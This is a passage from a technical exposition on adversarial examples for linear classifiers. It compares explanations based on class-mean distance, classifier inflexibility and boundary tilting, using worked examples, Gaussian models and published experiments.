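With q at 1%, these limits are about 0.31√d and 1.07√d times ρ.

The factor of √d arises because only the part of the noise that lies along w changes the score. A random vector typically has about 1/√d of its length along any fixed direction, so noise of length t moves an input towards or away from the boundary by about t/√d. When d is large, the part along w is nearly Gaussian with standard deviation t/√d, and a Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by more than 2.33 standard deviations about 1% of the time. To push 1% of noisy copies across the boundary, the noise therefore has to be about √d/2.33, or 0.43√d, times as long as the adversarial perturbation.

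In the line images, setting a to 0.1/√d keeps ρ at 0.1 at any image size. At 2,500 pixels, the classifier's robustness to random noise is then at least 15 times ρ.

Adding coordinates makes random noise less harmful, but it doesn't change the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation in the line images. The gap between the two doesn't show that a classifier is fragile, because the theorem applies equally to robust linear classifiers. For the half-black and half-white images, which have 10,000 pixels, random noise would have to be about 43 times as long as the adversarial perturbation, and that perturbation already turns half the picture grey. The theorem does explain how a classifier can pass every test with random noise and still fail against an attacker. *Robustness of classifiers*, by Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, extended the comparison to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries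 curve only gently, and to noise that is partly random and partly adversarial.

### Is inflexibility to blame?

A classifier with a curved boundary can use the direction of the line. Fawzi and colleagues give one for images of two by two pixels. If x₁ and x₂ are the top and bottom pixels of the left column, and x₃ and x₄ those of the right column, its score can be written as

(x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃)

Each bracket is the difference between two diagonally opposite pixels, so the brightness shift cancels. A vertical line gives both brackets the same sign and a score of +1. A horizontal line gives them opposite signs and a score of −1. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to make one of the brackets zero. The smallest change that does this moves the bracket's two pixel values towards each other by ½ each, and its ℓ2 size is 1/√2, or about 0.71, for every a. The best linear classifier has ρ = 2a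 on the same images, which is 0.1 when a is 0.05.

When a is small, no error-free classifier can be much more robust, because its boundary has to pass between a vertical-line image and a horizontal-line image that are only about √2 apart.

Fawzi and colleagues attribute this fragility to "low flexibility", meaning that linear classifiers are too rigid for the task. A flat boundary can separate the images only by their overall brightness, which is enough for perfect accuracy but has little to do with how a person would tell the classes apart. They call brightness a weak concept and orientation a strong one, and propose using ρ to compare the concepts learned by equally accurate classifiers.

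To support this more generally, they derive a bound for quadratic classifiers with scores of the form xᵀAx, where A is a symmetric matrix. For equally common classes and no errors, it is

ρ ≤ 2√(½K‖C₊ − C₋‖∗)

The entries of C₊ and C₋ are the class averages of the products xᵢxⱼ, and ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. K limits how much the largest positive and largest negative eigenvalues of A can differ in size. Two classes can have the same mean but differ in their averages of xᵢxⱼ, as the line images do, so a robust quadratic classifier may exist where no robust linear one does. The bound is loose, though, since for the two-by-two images it is about 2, almost three times the true ρ of the classifier above.

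A higher upper limit on robustness doesn't make any particular classifier more robust. In the journal version of their paper, Fawzi and colleagues added the caveat that, for a given problem, some linear classifiers may be more robust than some quadratic ones. These quadratic classifiers also aren't more flexible than linear ones in the ordinary sense, because they lack linear terms. A score of the form xᵀAx is the same for x and −x. In the balanced two-Gaussian model, each class is the other with all signs reversed, so every such classifier does no better than guessing, while a linear classifier can be very accurate.

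In the two-Gaussian model, the most robust classifier under an ℓ2 attack is linear, however close the two means are, so a more flexible classifier would be no more robust. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) derives limits on robustness for other kinds of data that also apply to every classifier. The inflexibility of linear classifiers is therefore a convincing explanation for their vulnerability only where a more flexible classifier is known to do better, as with the line images.

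Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, constructs more tasks on which simple classifiers can be accurate but never robust to ℓ∞ perturbations, while more complex classifiers can be robust. In some examples, the robust classifiers have to be exponentially more complex. For linear classifiers on one of these tasks, the robust error rate plus some fixed positive power of the standard error rate is at least 1, so the robust error approaches 100% as the standard error approaches zero. Nakkiran offers this as an alternative to Tsipras and colleagues' view that the data themselves can force a choice between accuracy and robustness.

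*Feature Purification* (2020) gives an example in which each input combines about k features out of d possible ones, with k much smaller than d. Each feature present has a strength of around 1/√k, and the label depends on a weighted sum of the features. A linear classifier has to give weight to all d features, so an attacker can change each one slightly and the effects add up. A perturbation with ℓ2 norm on the order of 1/√d is enough to defeat any linear classifier. A nonlinear classifier can instead ignore every feature weaker than 1/(2√k), so tiny changes to absent features have no effect, and it withstands nearly all perturbations well below 1/√k. With 10,000 possible features and 25 present, 1/√d is 0.01 and 1/√k is 0.2, though the actual thresholds also depend on constants.

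*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) places no restriction on the shape of the boundary. It compares the most accurate classifier possible with the one that has the highest robust accuracy under a budget of ε. If the boundary of the most accurate classifier is smooth, and the class densities meet some regularity conditions, the two boundaries are at most a constant times ε apart within any bounded region. If the boundary has corners, the gap is at most a constant times √ε. So a flexible enough classifier needs only a small shift of its boundary to be robust to a small budget. A small shift may not be enough if the boundary has to stay flat. In the line images, for example, the robust boundary has a different shape.

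### Support vector machines on digits and photographs

Fawzi and colleagues tested their account on two pairs of classes. One was handwritten 4s and 5s from MNIST, with 2,000 training images, each shifted by up to three pixels in a random direction. The other was aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with 1,000 training images. They scaled every image to length 1 and fitted a linear SVM and four nonlinear ones. Two of the nonlinear SVMs had polynomial boundaries, of degree 2 and 3. The other two used Gaussian kernels of different widths, and a narrower kernel allows a more intricate boundary.

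| SVM | Digits: test error | Digits: ρ | Photographs: test error | Photographs: ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Quadratic | 1.0% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15.0% | 0.04 |
| Gaussian, wide | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16.0% | 0.04 |
| Gaussian, narrow | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

κ, the average distance to the nearest image of the opposite class, is 0.39 for the photographs, against 0.72 for the digits. The linear SVM's ρ is about a tenth of κ in both cases, roughly the size of change that Fawzi and colleagues assume to be harmless.

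Half the class-mean distance is 0.14 for the digits and 0.06 for the photographs. Both are small compared with κ, and Fawzi and colleagues say that the linear SVM's fragility is therefore no surprise. But the bound also contains the error rate. They measured ρ on the training images, on which the linear SVM has error rates of 4.8% and 14.5%. With M = 1 and no intercept, the bounds are

digits: 0.14 + 2 × 0.048 ≈ 0.24

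photographs: 0.06 + 2 × 0.145 = 0.35

The bound for the digits is three times the measured value. The bound for the photographs is nearly uninformative, since no error-free classifier, linear or not, can have a ρ above 0.39 on them, because the nearest image of the opposite class always lies across its boundary. If the SVMs have intercepts, the error terms double, which weakens both bounds further. So the theorem alone does not establish that either classifier is fragile.

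Most of this looseness comes from treating every misclassified image as if it lay as far from the boundary as possible, when misclassified images usually lie fairly close to it. If they are on average no farther away than the other images, then by the exact formula for ρ the errors add at most 2 × 0.048 × 0.08, or about 0.008, for the digits and about 0.012 for the photographs. The ceilings fall to about 0.15 and 0.07. Under this assumption, which seems mild, the class means explain why no linear classifier with similar error rates could be much more robust than these two.

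The random-noise theorem fits the measurements closely. The linear SVM's robustness to random noise at the 1% level was 0.97 for the digits, about 12 times ρ, and 0.94 for the photographs, about 23 times ρ. The estimated ratio, 0.43√d, is 12 for the 784 pixels of a digit and 24 for the 3,072 values of a colour photograph.

The evidence on whether flexibility improves robustness is mixed. On the digits, all four nonlinear SVMs were more accurate and more robust than the linear one, and each had a ρ above 0.14, the most an error-free linear classifier could achieve. Their robustness may be slightly overstated, because the search for the smallest perturbation across a curved boundary may have missed it. On the photographs, the nonlinear SVMs were again more accurate, but the quadratic one was no more robust than the linear one (0.03 against 0.04), and even the narrow Gaussian kernel reached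 only 0.06.

The quadratic bound can't explain this failure. Before any allowance for errors, Fawzi and colleagues put it at 0.87 for the photographs, more than twice κ. They suggest the photographs need a still more flexible classifier or a better training method. Either may be true, but then low flexibility no longer predicts which classifiers will be fragile. An accurate classifier can have a boundary that bends enough and still be fragile because training placed the boundary badly.

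Their experiments with convolutional networks, the standard kind for images, gave similarly mixed results. They trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers on all ten CIFAR-10 categories, stopping early where necessary so that each had an error rate of about 35%. Adding a second layer made the network clearly more robust, but adding a third made little difference. Widening a one-layer network had almost no effect, and none of the networks was robust in absolute terms.

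Another limitation is that people usually apply linear classifiers to features computed from an image rather than directly to its pixels. The bound then holds for distances between feature vectors, which, as Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge, don't translate easily into changes to the image.

### Shifting inputs along the difference of the means

The class means also give an attacker something to aim at. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, move each input along the line joining the two means, towards the opposite class. This doesn't require any knowledge of the classifier's weights. If a linear classifier's weight vector has a positive cosine Δ with m₊ − m₋, they prove that the average shift needed is at most

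½‖m₊ − m₋‖₂ + 4MR/Δ

The first term is the same as before. Moving each class toward the other by half the distance between their means makes the means coincide, so a linear classifier gives both classes the same average score.

They tried this on 3s and 7s from MNIST with a shift of ℓ2 size 4. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39%, which is worse than guessing. This is a large shift. Fawzi and colleagues mention an example of Goodfellow's in which an ℓ2 change of 3.96 is enough to turn a natural 3 into a natural 7. But a shift along the difference of the means doesn't turn one digit into the other. Tramèr and colleagues report that the correct labels remain obvious, although some images show a faint "ghost" of the other digit.

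The same altered images also fooled more flexible classifiers. Accuracy fell from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic classifier, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected neural network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. The theorem about class means covers only the linear classifier, but changing images along the direction it identifies hurt two of the three nonlinear classifiers almost as much.

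Tramèr and colleagues also used the attack on classifiers that detect malicious Android apps from 1,000 yes-or-no features. These classifiers were more than 94% accurate, but changing fewer than ten features per app on average reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 65% and a neural network's to 72%.

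## The claim that a tilted boundary is the cause

The average distance from the data to an error-free linear classifier's boundary is at most half the distance between the class means. It equals that maximum if the classifier's weight vector points along the line joining the two means, and is smaller otherwise. Tanay and Griffin base their explanation of adversarial examples on this reduction in distance. In their view, adversarial examples exist when the boundary passes close to the region that the data occupy, and a flat boundary comes close by tilting.

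### A boundary that runs alongside the data

Tanay and Griffin start from an apparent contradiction. A good classifier separates the classes almost perfectly, which suggests that the classes are far apart, yet almost every image is close to another that the classifier puts in a different class. Szegedy and colleagues, who reported the problem in deep networks in 2013, suggested that the misclassified images lie in tiny pockets scattered densely through image space, much as rational numbers are among the real numbers.

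Tanay and Griffin construct a classifier of this kind for single numbers. It answers "positive" for positive irrational and negative rational numbers, and "negative" for the rest. A number drawn at random from a continuous range is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier gets it right with probability 1. But every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, and the classifier gets those wrong. Tanay and Griffin object that nobody has explained why training would produce such a strange rule. Tanay (2018), in *Adversarial Examples, Explained*, adds that the idea cannot account for linear classifiers, which are also vulnerable.

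Their own explanation doesn't rely on pockets. Natural images fill only a thin part of the space of possible images. Training data constrain the boundary within that part but do little to constrain it elsewhere. So a boundary can divide the data correctly and still run close alongside them. A small step away from the data then crosses the boundary, though a random step of the same size rarely does.

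The simplest example, from Tanay and Griffin's 2018 paper, has two dimensions. All the data lie on a horizontal line, with one class to the left of the origin and the other to the right. Any line through the origin separates the classes perfectly unless it is horizontal. If the weight vector makes an angle θ with the horizontal, an input one unit from the origin is cos θ from the boundary. That distance is 1 when θ is 0° and the boundary is vertical, 0.5 when θ is 60°, and 0.017 when θ is 89°. Tanay uses an example like this to argue that adversarial examples don't require high dimension.

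### Mirror images

The usual way to attack a linear classifier is to increase the perturbation until the classifier gets nearly all inputs wrong. When this takes a large perturbation, it is unclear whether the altered images are still adversarial examples or have become genuine members of the other class. Tanay and Griffin wanted a criterion that doesn't depend on a threshold, and based one on reflection.

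The mirror image of an input x is its reflection through the boundary:

x′ = x − 2(w·x + b)w / ‖w‖₂²

The point x′ is twice as far from x as the boundary is, and it has exactly the opposite score. The classifier is therefore as confident about x′ as about x, but puts them in opposite classes. The point halfway between them lies on the boundary.

Tanay and Griffin reason that a boundary is in the right place if each of these halfway points lies between the two classes, which they take to mean that x′ belongs to the other class. They conclude that a linear classifier has no adversarial examples if and only if each class is the mirror image of the other. The classifier for half-black and half-white images meets this condition, since reflection turns a black half white and leaves the noisy half unchanged.

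The condition is very strict. Handwritten 3s are not reflections of handwritten 7s through any flat boundary, so every linear classifier for them has adversarial examples in this sense, no matter how large the perturbations have to be.

The test also doesn't account for the size of a perturbation. In the example with 10,000 independent weak features, reflection through the nearest centroid boundary turns the distribution of each class into that of the other, so the classifier passes. Yet changing every feature by 3% of its standard deviation reduces its accuracy to 50%. Passing it is defensible, because the same change would defeat any classifier, but this means a classifier can pass the test without being robust to small changes.

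### Adversarial strength and the tilting angle

A reflection that turns one class into the other must also move the mean of the first class to the mean of the second. Only the boundary of the nearest centroid classifier does this, so no other linear classifier can meet the strict condition. The nearest centroid classifier doesn't always meet it either, because the two classes can have different shapes even though their means mirror each other. Tanay and Griffin nevertheless treat the nearest centroid classifier as the one for which the problem is mildest, and measure other classifiers against it.

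Their measure, adversarial strength, uses only the class means. Let m₊′ be the mirror image of m₊. Then the strength of the adversarial examples for class +1 is

arctan( ‖m₋ − m₊′‖₂ / ‖m₊ − m₊′‖₂ )

The numerator is the distance from the mirror image to the other class's mean, and the denominator is its distance from its own class's mean. Strength is zero if m₊′ coincides with m₋. It approaches 90° as the boundary approaches m₊, because m₊′ then approaches m₊ too.

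When the boundary passes midway between the means, strength equals the tilting angle θ, the angle between w and m₊ − m₋. The circle with the segment from m₊ to m₋ as a diameter has its centre on the boundary, so m₊′, the reflection of m₊ across the boundary, is also on the circle. An angle inscribed in a semicircle is a right angle, so m₊, m₋ and m₊′ form a triangle with a right angle at m₊′. If h is half the distance between the means, m₊ is h cos θ from the boundary, so the side from m₊ to m₊′ is 2h cos θ long and the side from m₊′ to m₋ is 2h sin θ. The ratio of the second side to the first is tan θ, so strength, which is the arctangent of this ratio, is θ.

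If the boundary is off-centre, the two classes have different strengths. Suppose it is a distance rh from the midpoint of the means. For the class whose mean is closer to the boundary, the strength is

arctan( √(sin²θ + r²) / (cos θ − r) )

and for the other class the minus sign becomes a plus. With no tilt at all and r = 0.9, the strengths are about 84° and 25°. A boundary can therefore be fragile for one class simply because it is too close to that class, without tilting.

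A two-dimensional plot can show these angles, whatever the size of the images. Tanay and Griffin project the data onto what they call the tilting plane, which contains both w and m₊ − m₋. The boundary appears there as a straight line, and the projection preserves each input's ℓ2 distance to the boundary.

The nearest centroid classifier is a convenient reference because calculating it requires only the data, but it isn't necessarily the correct classifier. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) instead compares a classifier's weight vector with that of the rule that defines the true labels. These two references can point in different directions, so a classifier may be tilted from one but not the other.

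### Tilting without changing the answers

An accurate classifier's boundary can come very close to a class only if the class hardly varies along w. Tanay and Griffin point out that if a class has standard deviation σ along w, its mean has to be more than about σ from the boundary, or a sizeable share of the class falls on the wrong side. Their argument assumes that the class has no extreme outliers.

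The extreme case is a direction in which the data do not vary. Let u be a vector of length 1 with u·x = 0 for every unmodified input x. Replacing w with w + ku leaves the score and classification of each of these inputs unchanged, because the added term contributes k(u·x) = 0. But if w is perpendicular to u, the weight vector's length grows from ‖w‖₂ to √(‖w‖₂² + k²), so every distance to the boundary shrinks. With ‖w‖₂ = 1 and k = 10, the boundary is about ten times closer to every input.

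Two identical pixels provide such a direction, since their difference is always zero. Changing their weights from ½ and ½ to 10 and −9, as in the earlier duplicated-pixel example, tilts the boundary in that direction. The angle between the two pairs of weights is about 87°.

Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, did this deliberately to a logistic regression that classifies 3s and 7s. For u, they used the last principal component, the direction along which the data vary least. They expected it to involve pixels near the edge of the image, which no digit touches. They made five classifiers with k between 0 and 100. All five had a test error of 2.0%, so testing on ordinary digits couldn't distinguish them, but the perturbation needed to fool them got smaller as k grew.

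Directions with a little variance work almost as well. For a direction z, Tanay and Griffin write the weight vector as

w = cos(θ) v + sin(θ) z

where v is a direction perpendicular to z and both have length 1. Here θ is the inclination of w towards z. Tilting the boundary means raising θ from θ₁ to θ₂. Suppose that the data, taken as a whole, follow a Gaussian distribution centred on the boundary, with variance V along v and a smaller variance V_z along z, and that the two coordinates are independent. The share of inputs whose label changes is then

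(1/π) [ arctan(√(V_z/V) tan θ₂) − arctan(√(V_z/V) tan θ₁) ]

The formula comes from rescaling the two axes so that the Gaussian becomes round. The old and new boundaries are then two lines through its centre. If they cross at an angle α, the wedges between them contain a fraction α/π of the data. Rescaling also multiplies the tangent of each line's inclination by √(V_z/V), so if this factor is small, even a large rotation becomes a tiny one.

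In Tanay and Griffin's example, the variances are 1 and 0.000001, and the inclination rises from 9° to 81°. The ratio √(V_z/V) is 0.001, so rescaling reduces the two inclinations to about 0.009° and 0.36°. The share of inputs whose label changes is the difference between these two angles divided by 180°, so the original 72° rotation changes the label of about 0.2% of inputs.

The same formula gives the effect of tilting further, and the average distance to the boundary follows from the variance along w:

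| Inclination | Labels changed since 9° | Average distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 9° | 0% | 0.79 |
| 81° | 0.2% | 0.12 |
| 89° | 1.8% | 0.014 |
| 89.9° | 17% | 0.0016 |

Tilting the boundary to 89° brings it 56 times closer but changes fewer than 2% of labels. The tilt changes many labels only when the tiny variation along z contributes as much to the score as the variation along v.

This example has a single Gaussian centred on the boundary, so many inputs are close enough to switch sides when the boundary tilts. With two separated classes, tilting reduces accuracy even less. One example is the two-Gaussian model with means (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and standard deviations of 1 in the first coordinate and 0.001 in the second. Without any tilt, standard accuracy is 99.87%, and reducing it to 50% takes an ℓ2 budget of 3. Tilting the weight vector by 89° towards the second coordinate lowers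 standard accuracy only to 99.86%, but reduces the required budget to 0.052.

If z is perpendicular to m₊ − m₋, the tilting angle is at least as large as the inclination. Tanay and Griffin conclude that if the data have directions of sufficiently low variance, then for any linear classifier and any adversarial strength below 90°, there is another linear classifier that performs the same, or almost the same, and has adversarial examples of that strength.

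### Why training would tilt the boundary

This result shows that fragile, accurate classifiers exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. Tilting the boundary along a completely flat direction leaves every training score unchanged, so it doesn't lower the training loss. An SVM's penalty on the length of w discourages the tilt, because the extra component lengthens w without improving the fit.

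Some directions are flat only in the training data, and new data vary along them. The idea of tilting came from work on such directions, which describes an effect called data piling. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) explains that data piling occurs when several training inputs have the same projection onto the weight vector. If there are at least about as many dimensions as training examples, there are directions along which all the examples of one class project to a single point and all those of the other class to another. A boundary perpendicular to such a direction matches the label of every training example, including any wrong labels, but this perfect fit doesn't carry over to new inputs because they vary along that direction.

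Tanay and Griffin therefore attribute strong tilting to overfitting, in which a classifier fits chance patterns in its training data. Tanay argues that most of a linear classifier's capacity to fit data comes from being able to tilt away from the nearest centroid classifier. When images vary very little in most directions, the classifier can tilt to separate the classes in its training data, even if no flat boundary could separate them in the full population. In Tanay and Griffin's experiments with SVMs, the tilt grew as they weakened the regularisation.

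Neural networks show some signs of the same effect. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that training on data confined to a linear subspace leaves a small network with a large gradient perpendicular to that subspace. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, conjectured that robust training works by removing tilt along low-variance directions. When they trained small networks on two Gaussian clouds in the plane, ordinary training gave a tilted boundary, and training against a stronger attacker removed more of the tilt. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found boundaries close to natural images in many directions, but left the connection with overfitting to future work.

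### Three types of adversarial example

Some tilting is useful because the nearest centroid classifier is rarely the most accurate linear classifier. Tanay and Griffin separate useful tilt from wasted tilt by comparing each classifier's tilting angle with its error rate. Among classifiers with an error rate no higher than the nearest centroid classifier's, they call one optimal if no other with the same error rate has a smaller tilting angle. The optimal classifiers form a curve from the nearest centroid classifier to the lowest error rate that any linear classifier can reach, where the tilting angle is θ*.

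Type 0 adversarial examples affect the nearest centroid classifier. Type 1 examples affect classifiers with tilting angles up to θ*, where more tilt can increase accuracy. Type 2 examples affect classifiers tilted by more than θ*. Such a classifier is always a poor choice, because another one has less tilt and makes no more errors. The classifier tilted by 89° in the two-Gaussian example is one of these, since the most accurate classifier there has no tilt.

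Tanay and Griffin put much of the earlier evidence on linear classifiers at the mild end of this scale. They point out that the weights of Goodfellow and his co-authors' logistic regression look roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7, so the classifier is close to the nearest centroid classifier. They therefore disagree with Goodfellow and his co-authors that the perturbation that fools it is not readily recognisable as having anything to do with the relationship between 3s and 7s. The perturbations needed to fool it are also plainly visible. Tanay and Griffin regard this as a much weaker phenomenon than the invisible, noise-like perturbations that fool GoogLeNet, which they suspect are type 2.

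The types have limits as a diagnosis. They depend on the size of the tilt but not its direction, so if θ* is 40°, a classifier tilted by 30° in a useless direction counts as type 1 even though the tilt does not improve its accuracy. Finding θ* also requires knowing the best possible error rate on the whole population, which can only be estimated for real images. Finally, Tanay and Griffin note that nothing in theory limits θ*, so on some problems the most accurate linear classifier may be strongly tilted and still count as type 1.

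### One factor from the data and one from the classifier

In their 2018 paper, Tanay and Griffin replaced adversarial strength with a simpler measure, the mean signed distance to the boundary, in which misclassified inputs count as negative. When the classes are equally common, it is

w·(m₊ − m₋) / (2‖w‖₂)

as in the proof of the class-mean bound. The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Therefore

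mean signed distance = ½‖m₊ − m₋‖₂ cos θ

The first factor is a property of the data, and no choice of classifier can change it. The second is a property of the classifier's direction relative to the data. The proof by Fawzi and colleagues uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to replace cos θ with its largest possible value, 1, which gives a ceiling for all linear classifiers at once. Tanay and Griffin keep the cosine and get the exact value for one of them. Putting it into the earlier formula for average robustness gives

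ρ = ½‖m₊ − m₋‖₂ cos θ + 2R × (mean distance of the misclassified inputs)

where R is the error rate. The two explanations are therefore compatible. A classifier that makes few errors can have a small ρ because the class means are close together, because its weight vector is nearly perpendicular to the line between them, or both.

In the earlier example with points at (10, 0.01) and (−10, −0.01), the first factor is 10. The classifier that uses only the second coordinate has a tilting angle of 89.94°, whose cosine is 0.001, so the product is 0.01, as found before. A very robust classifier is possible for this data, and all the fragility comes from the angle.

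Real data are more mixed. Fawzi and colleagues didn't report an angle for their linear SVM on handwritten 4s and 5s, but their figures allow a rough estimate. They measured ρ as 0.08 and half the distance between the class means as 0.14. The mean signed distance can't exceed ρ, so if the classes were equally common, cos θ was at most 0.08/0.14, or 0.57, and the SVM was tilted by at least about 55°. Both figures are rounded to two decimal places, so this minimum could be as low as 51°. If the misclassified digits were on average no farther from the boundary than the others, the same figures give a maximum of about 59°, before allowing for rounding.

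Tilt therefore removed a little over 40% of the distance that this classifier's class means allowed. But the means are so close together that, even with no tilt and a similar number of errors, its ρ would have been only about 0.15, less than half the 0.32 of the most robust nonlinear SVM on the same digits. For the photographs of aeroplanes and cars, the minimum tilt is about 48°, but the distances are so small that rounding could lower it to 35°.

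If one class is more common than the other, the intercept no longer cancels in the identity, and the angle doesn't determine the mean signed distance. Even with equal classes, the mean doesn't show whether the boundary is very close to one class and far from the other, as in the off-centre example above.

The angle is also a poor guide to ℓ∞ attacks. In the earlier example of a nearest centroid classifier fitted to one useful coordinate and 10,000 noise coordinates, the chance weights on the noise tilt its weight vector by about 18° from the line between the true class means. This reduces the ℓ2 distance by a factor of cos 18° ≈ 0.95, from 3 to 2.85. But the ℓ∞ distance falls from 3 to 0.11, because a modest tilt spread over thousands of coordinates can make ‖w‖₁ very large.

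### Fragile without any tilt

The images of a single line show that a linear classifier can be fragile without being tilted. The most robust error-free linear classifier for these images weights every pixel equally, and the class means differ equally in every pixel, so the weight vector is parallel to the line between the means. The boundary also passes midway between the means, which makes this the nearest centroid classifier. Its tilting angle and adversarial strength are both zero, although ρ = a√d can be as small as one likes.

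The strict mirror condition does detect the problem. Reflecting a vertical-line image through the boundary darkens it slightly but leaves the line vertical, so the result doesn't belong to the horizontal class. Tanay and Griffin would classify such images as type 0 adversarial examples, supposedly the mildest type, but the change to the image is invisible when a is small enough. The strength measure doesn't detect this because it is an angle, and angles don't depend on scale. Reducing a moves the means closer together and the boundary closer to both without changing any of the proportions.

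Tilt is therefore sufficient for fragility but not necessary. If an accurate classifier's tilting angle is close to 90°, its boundary must be close to most of the data, relative to the distance between the class means. But even if the angle is zero, ρ is only about as large as the class means allow, which may be very small. Tanay and Griffin partly concede this in their conclusion, where they attribute types 0 and 1 to the limited expressiveness of linear models. This explanation is close to the "low flexibility" explanation of Fawzi and colleagues, and it leaves tilting as the cause of type 2 only.

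Their observation about low variance holds up better than their claim about the angle. All vertical-line images have the same total brightness as each other, as do all horizontal-line images, and the two classes differ slightly. Each class therefore has zero variance along w, so the boundary can come close to both without causing errors. The dataset as a whole varies along w only because of the difference between the classes. An accurate linear classifier whose boundary is very close to both classes in ℓ2 has to rely on a direction along which each class hardly varies, whether or not that direction is tilted away from the line between the means.

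## Whether the most accurate linear classifier can be fragile

The most accurate linear classifier can be very fragile even when there is no fitting error. In the two-Gaussian model, anyone who knows the true means and covariance can calculate this classifier directly, as if from unlimited data. Tanay and Griffin blame overfitting for the most strongly tilted boundaries, but if that were the explanation, the fragility should disappear in this case.

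### The most accurate weights

When the classes are balanced, standard accuracy is Φ(w·μ / √(wᵀΣw)), so the most accurate classifier is the one with the largest ratio of mean score to standard deviation. Suppose that the coordinates vary independently and that coordinate i has standard deviation σᵢ. If uᵢ = wᵢσᵢ, the ratio becomes

(u₁μ₁/σ₁ + … + u_dμ_d/σ_d) / ‖u‖₂

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is largest when each uᵢ is proportional to μᵢ/σᵢ, which makes wᵢ proportional to μᵢ/σᵢ². For correlated coordinates, the same argument along the principal axes of the data gives

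w = Σ⁻¹μ

with an accuracy of Φ(√(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ)). Statisticians call this rule Fisher's linear discriminant. No classifier of any shape is more accurate in this model.

Dividing by the variance gives low-variance directions more relative weight. A coordinate with means of ±0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01 separates the classes as well as one with means of ±3 and a standard deviation of 1, but the first gets a weight of 0.03/0.01² = 300 and the second a weight of 3. The attacker's perturbation is measured in the original units, so the attacker can reverse the first coordinate, which has 100 times the weight, with a perturbation a hundredth as large.

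### A two-dimensional example

Let μ = (2, 0.3), with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The first coordinate alone gives an accuracy of Φ(2), or 97.7%, and the second alone gives Φ(3), or 99.87%. The most accurate classifier combines them with weights (2/1², 0.3/0.1²) = (2, 30) and reaches Φ(√13), or 99.98%.

The class means have scores of 13 and −13, and w has length 30.07, so each mean is 0.43 from this classifier's boundary. Each mean is 2.02 from the boundary of the nearest centroid classifier, which has weights (2, 0.3). The angle between the two weight vectors is about 78°. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 reduces the accuracy of the most accurate classifier to Φ((13 − 0.5 × 30.07)/√13), or about 29%. The same budget reduces the nearest centroid classifier's accuracy from 98.0% to 93.8%.

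Overfitting can't explain this result, because the calculation uses no training sample. All of the 78° tilt improves standard accuracy, so these adversarial examples would be type 1 in Tanay and Griffin's scheme, not type 2.

The most accurate linear classifier can be arbitrarily fragile. If the second coordinate's mean and standard deviation shrink by a factor of ten, to 0.03 and 0.01, this classifier is still 99.98% accurate, but its boundary is now only 0.043 from the class means. The nearest centroid classifier hardly changes, with a standard accuracy of 97.7% and an accuracy of 93.3% under a budget of 0.5.

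If some direction has no variance and the class means don't differ along it, Σ has no inverse and many classifiers tie for the highest accuracy. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) proves that gradient descent from random starting weights can then end at a very fragile one. Training doesn't change the random weights on the unused coordinates, so adding more such coordinates makes the resulting classifier less robust.

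Low-dimensional data don't always make the most accurate classifier fragile. In *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021), the inputs have d coordinates but depend on only k hidden ones. The most accurate classifier labels some inputs correctly even though they lie within the ℓ2 budget of its boundary, but the share of such inputs falls to zero as d/k grows. The result requires every hidden direction to be stretched enough in the full input space, which rules out directions like the second coordinate above, where both the class difference and the variance are small.

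Robust accuracy compares the classifier's answer with the label that the input had before the attack, but the mistakes it counts in the two-dimensional example arguably aren't errors. The most damaging change of size 0.5 moves the mean of class +1 from (2, 0.3) to about (1.97, −0.20). For unmodified data, an input at that point is about 58 times more likely to come from class −1, so "−1" is the sensible answer for anyone who doesn't suspect an attack. Petersen and Zech count only changes that keep the true class, so under their definition a classifier that is right wherever data occur has no adversarial examples if the data fill the whole input space.

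### The most robust classifier

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, found the classifier with the highest robust accuracy when the classes are balanced. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, put this result, which has a short proof, in a simpler form.

Suppose an attacker subtracts the same vector z from every input of class +1 and adds it to every input of class −1. The altered data again form two Gaussian clouds, now with means μ − z and −(μ − z). No classifier can be more accurate on them than

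Φ( √((μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z)) )

The attacker therefore chooses the z within the budget that makes this value smallest. This is the permitted shift that most reduces the separation between the classes, measured relative to their spread. The most accurate classifier for the shifted data has weights

w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z)

This classifier reaches the ceiling even when the attacker can choose a different change for each input. If another permitted shift lowered its scores by more than z does, moving z slightly towards that shift would reduce the separation further, contradicting the choice of z as the shift that reduces it most. So z is the worst attack on this classifier, and w·z equals ε times the dual norm of w. Substituting this into the formula for robust accuracy gives the value above. The argument works for every norm, and the ceiling applies to all classifiers, linear or not.

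Dan and colleagues call twice the square root in this formula the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio. Under ℓ∞ attacks, this ratio can differ greatly between problems with the same standard accuracy, such as the earlier examples with one strong coordinate and with 10,000 weak features.

For ℓ2 attacks, Kumano writes the same classifier as

w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ

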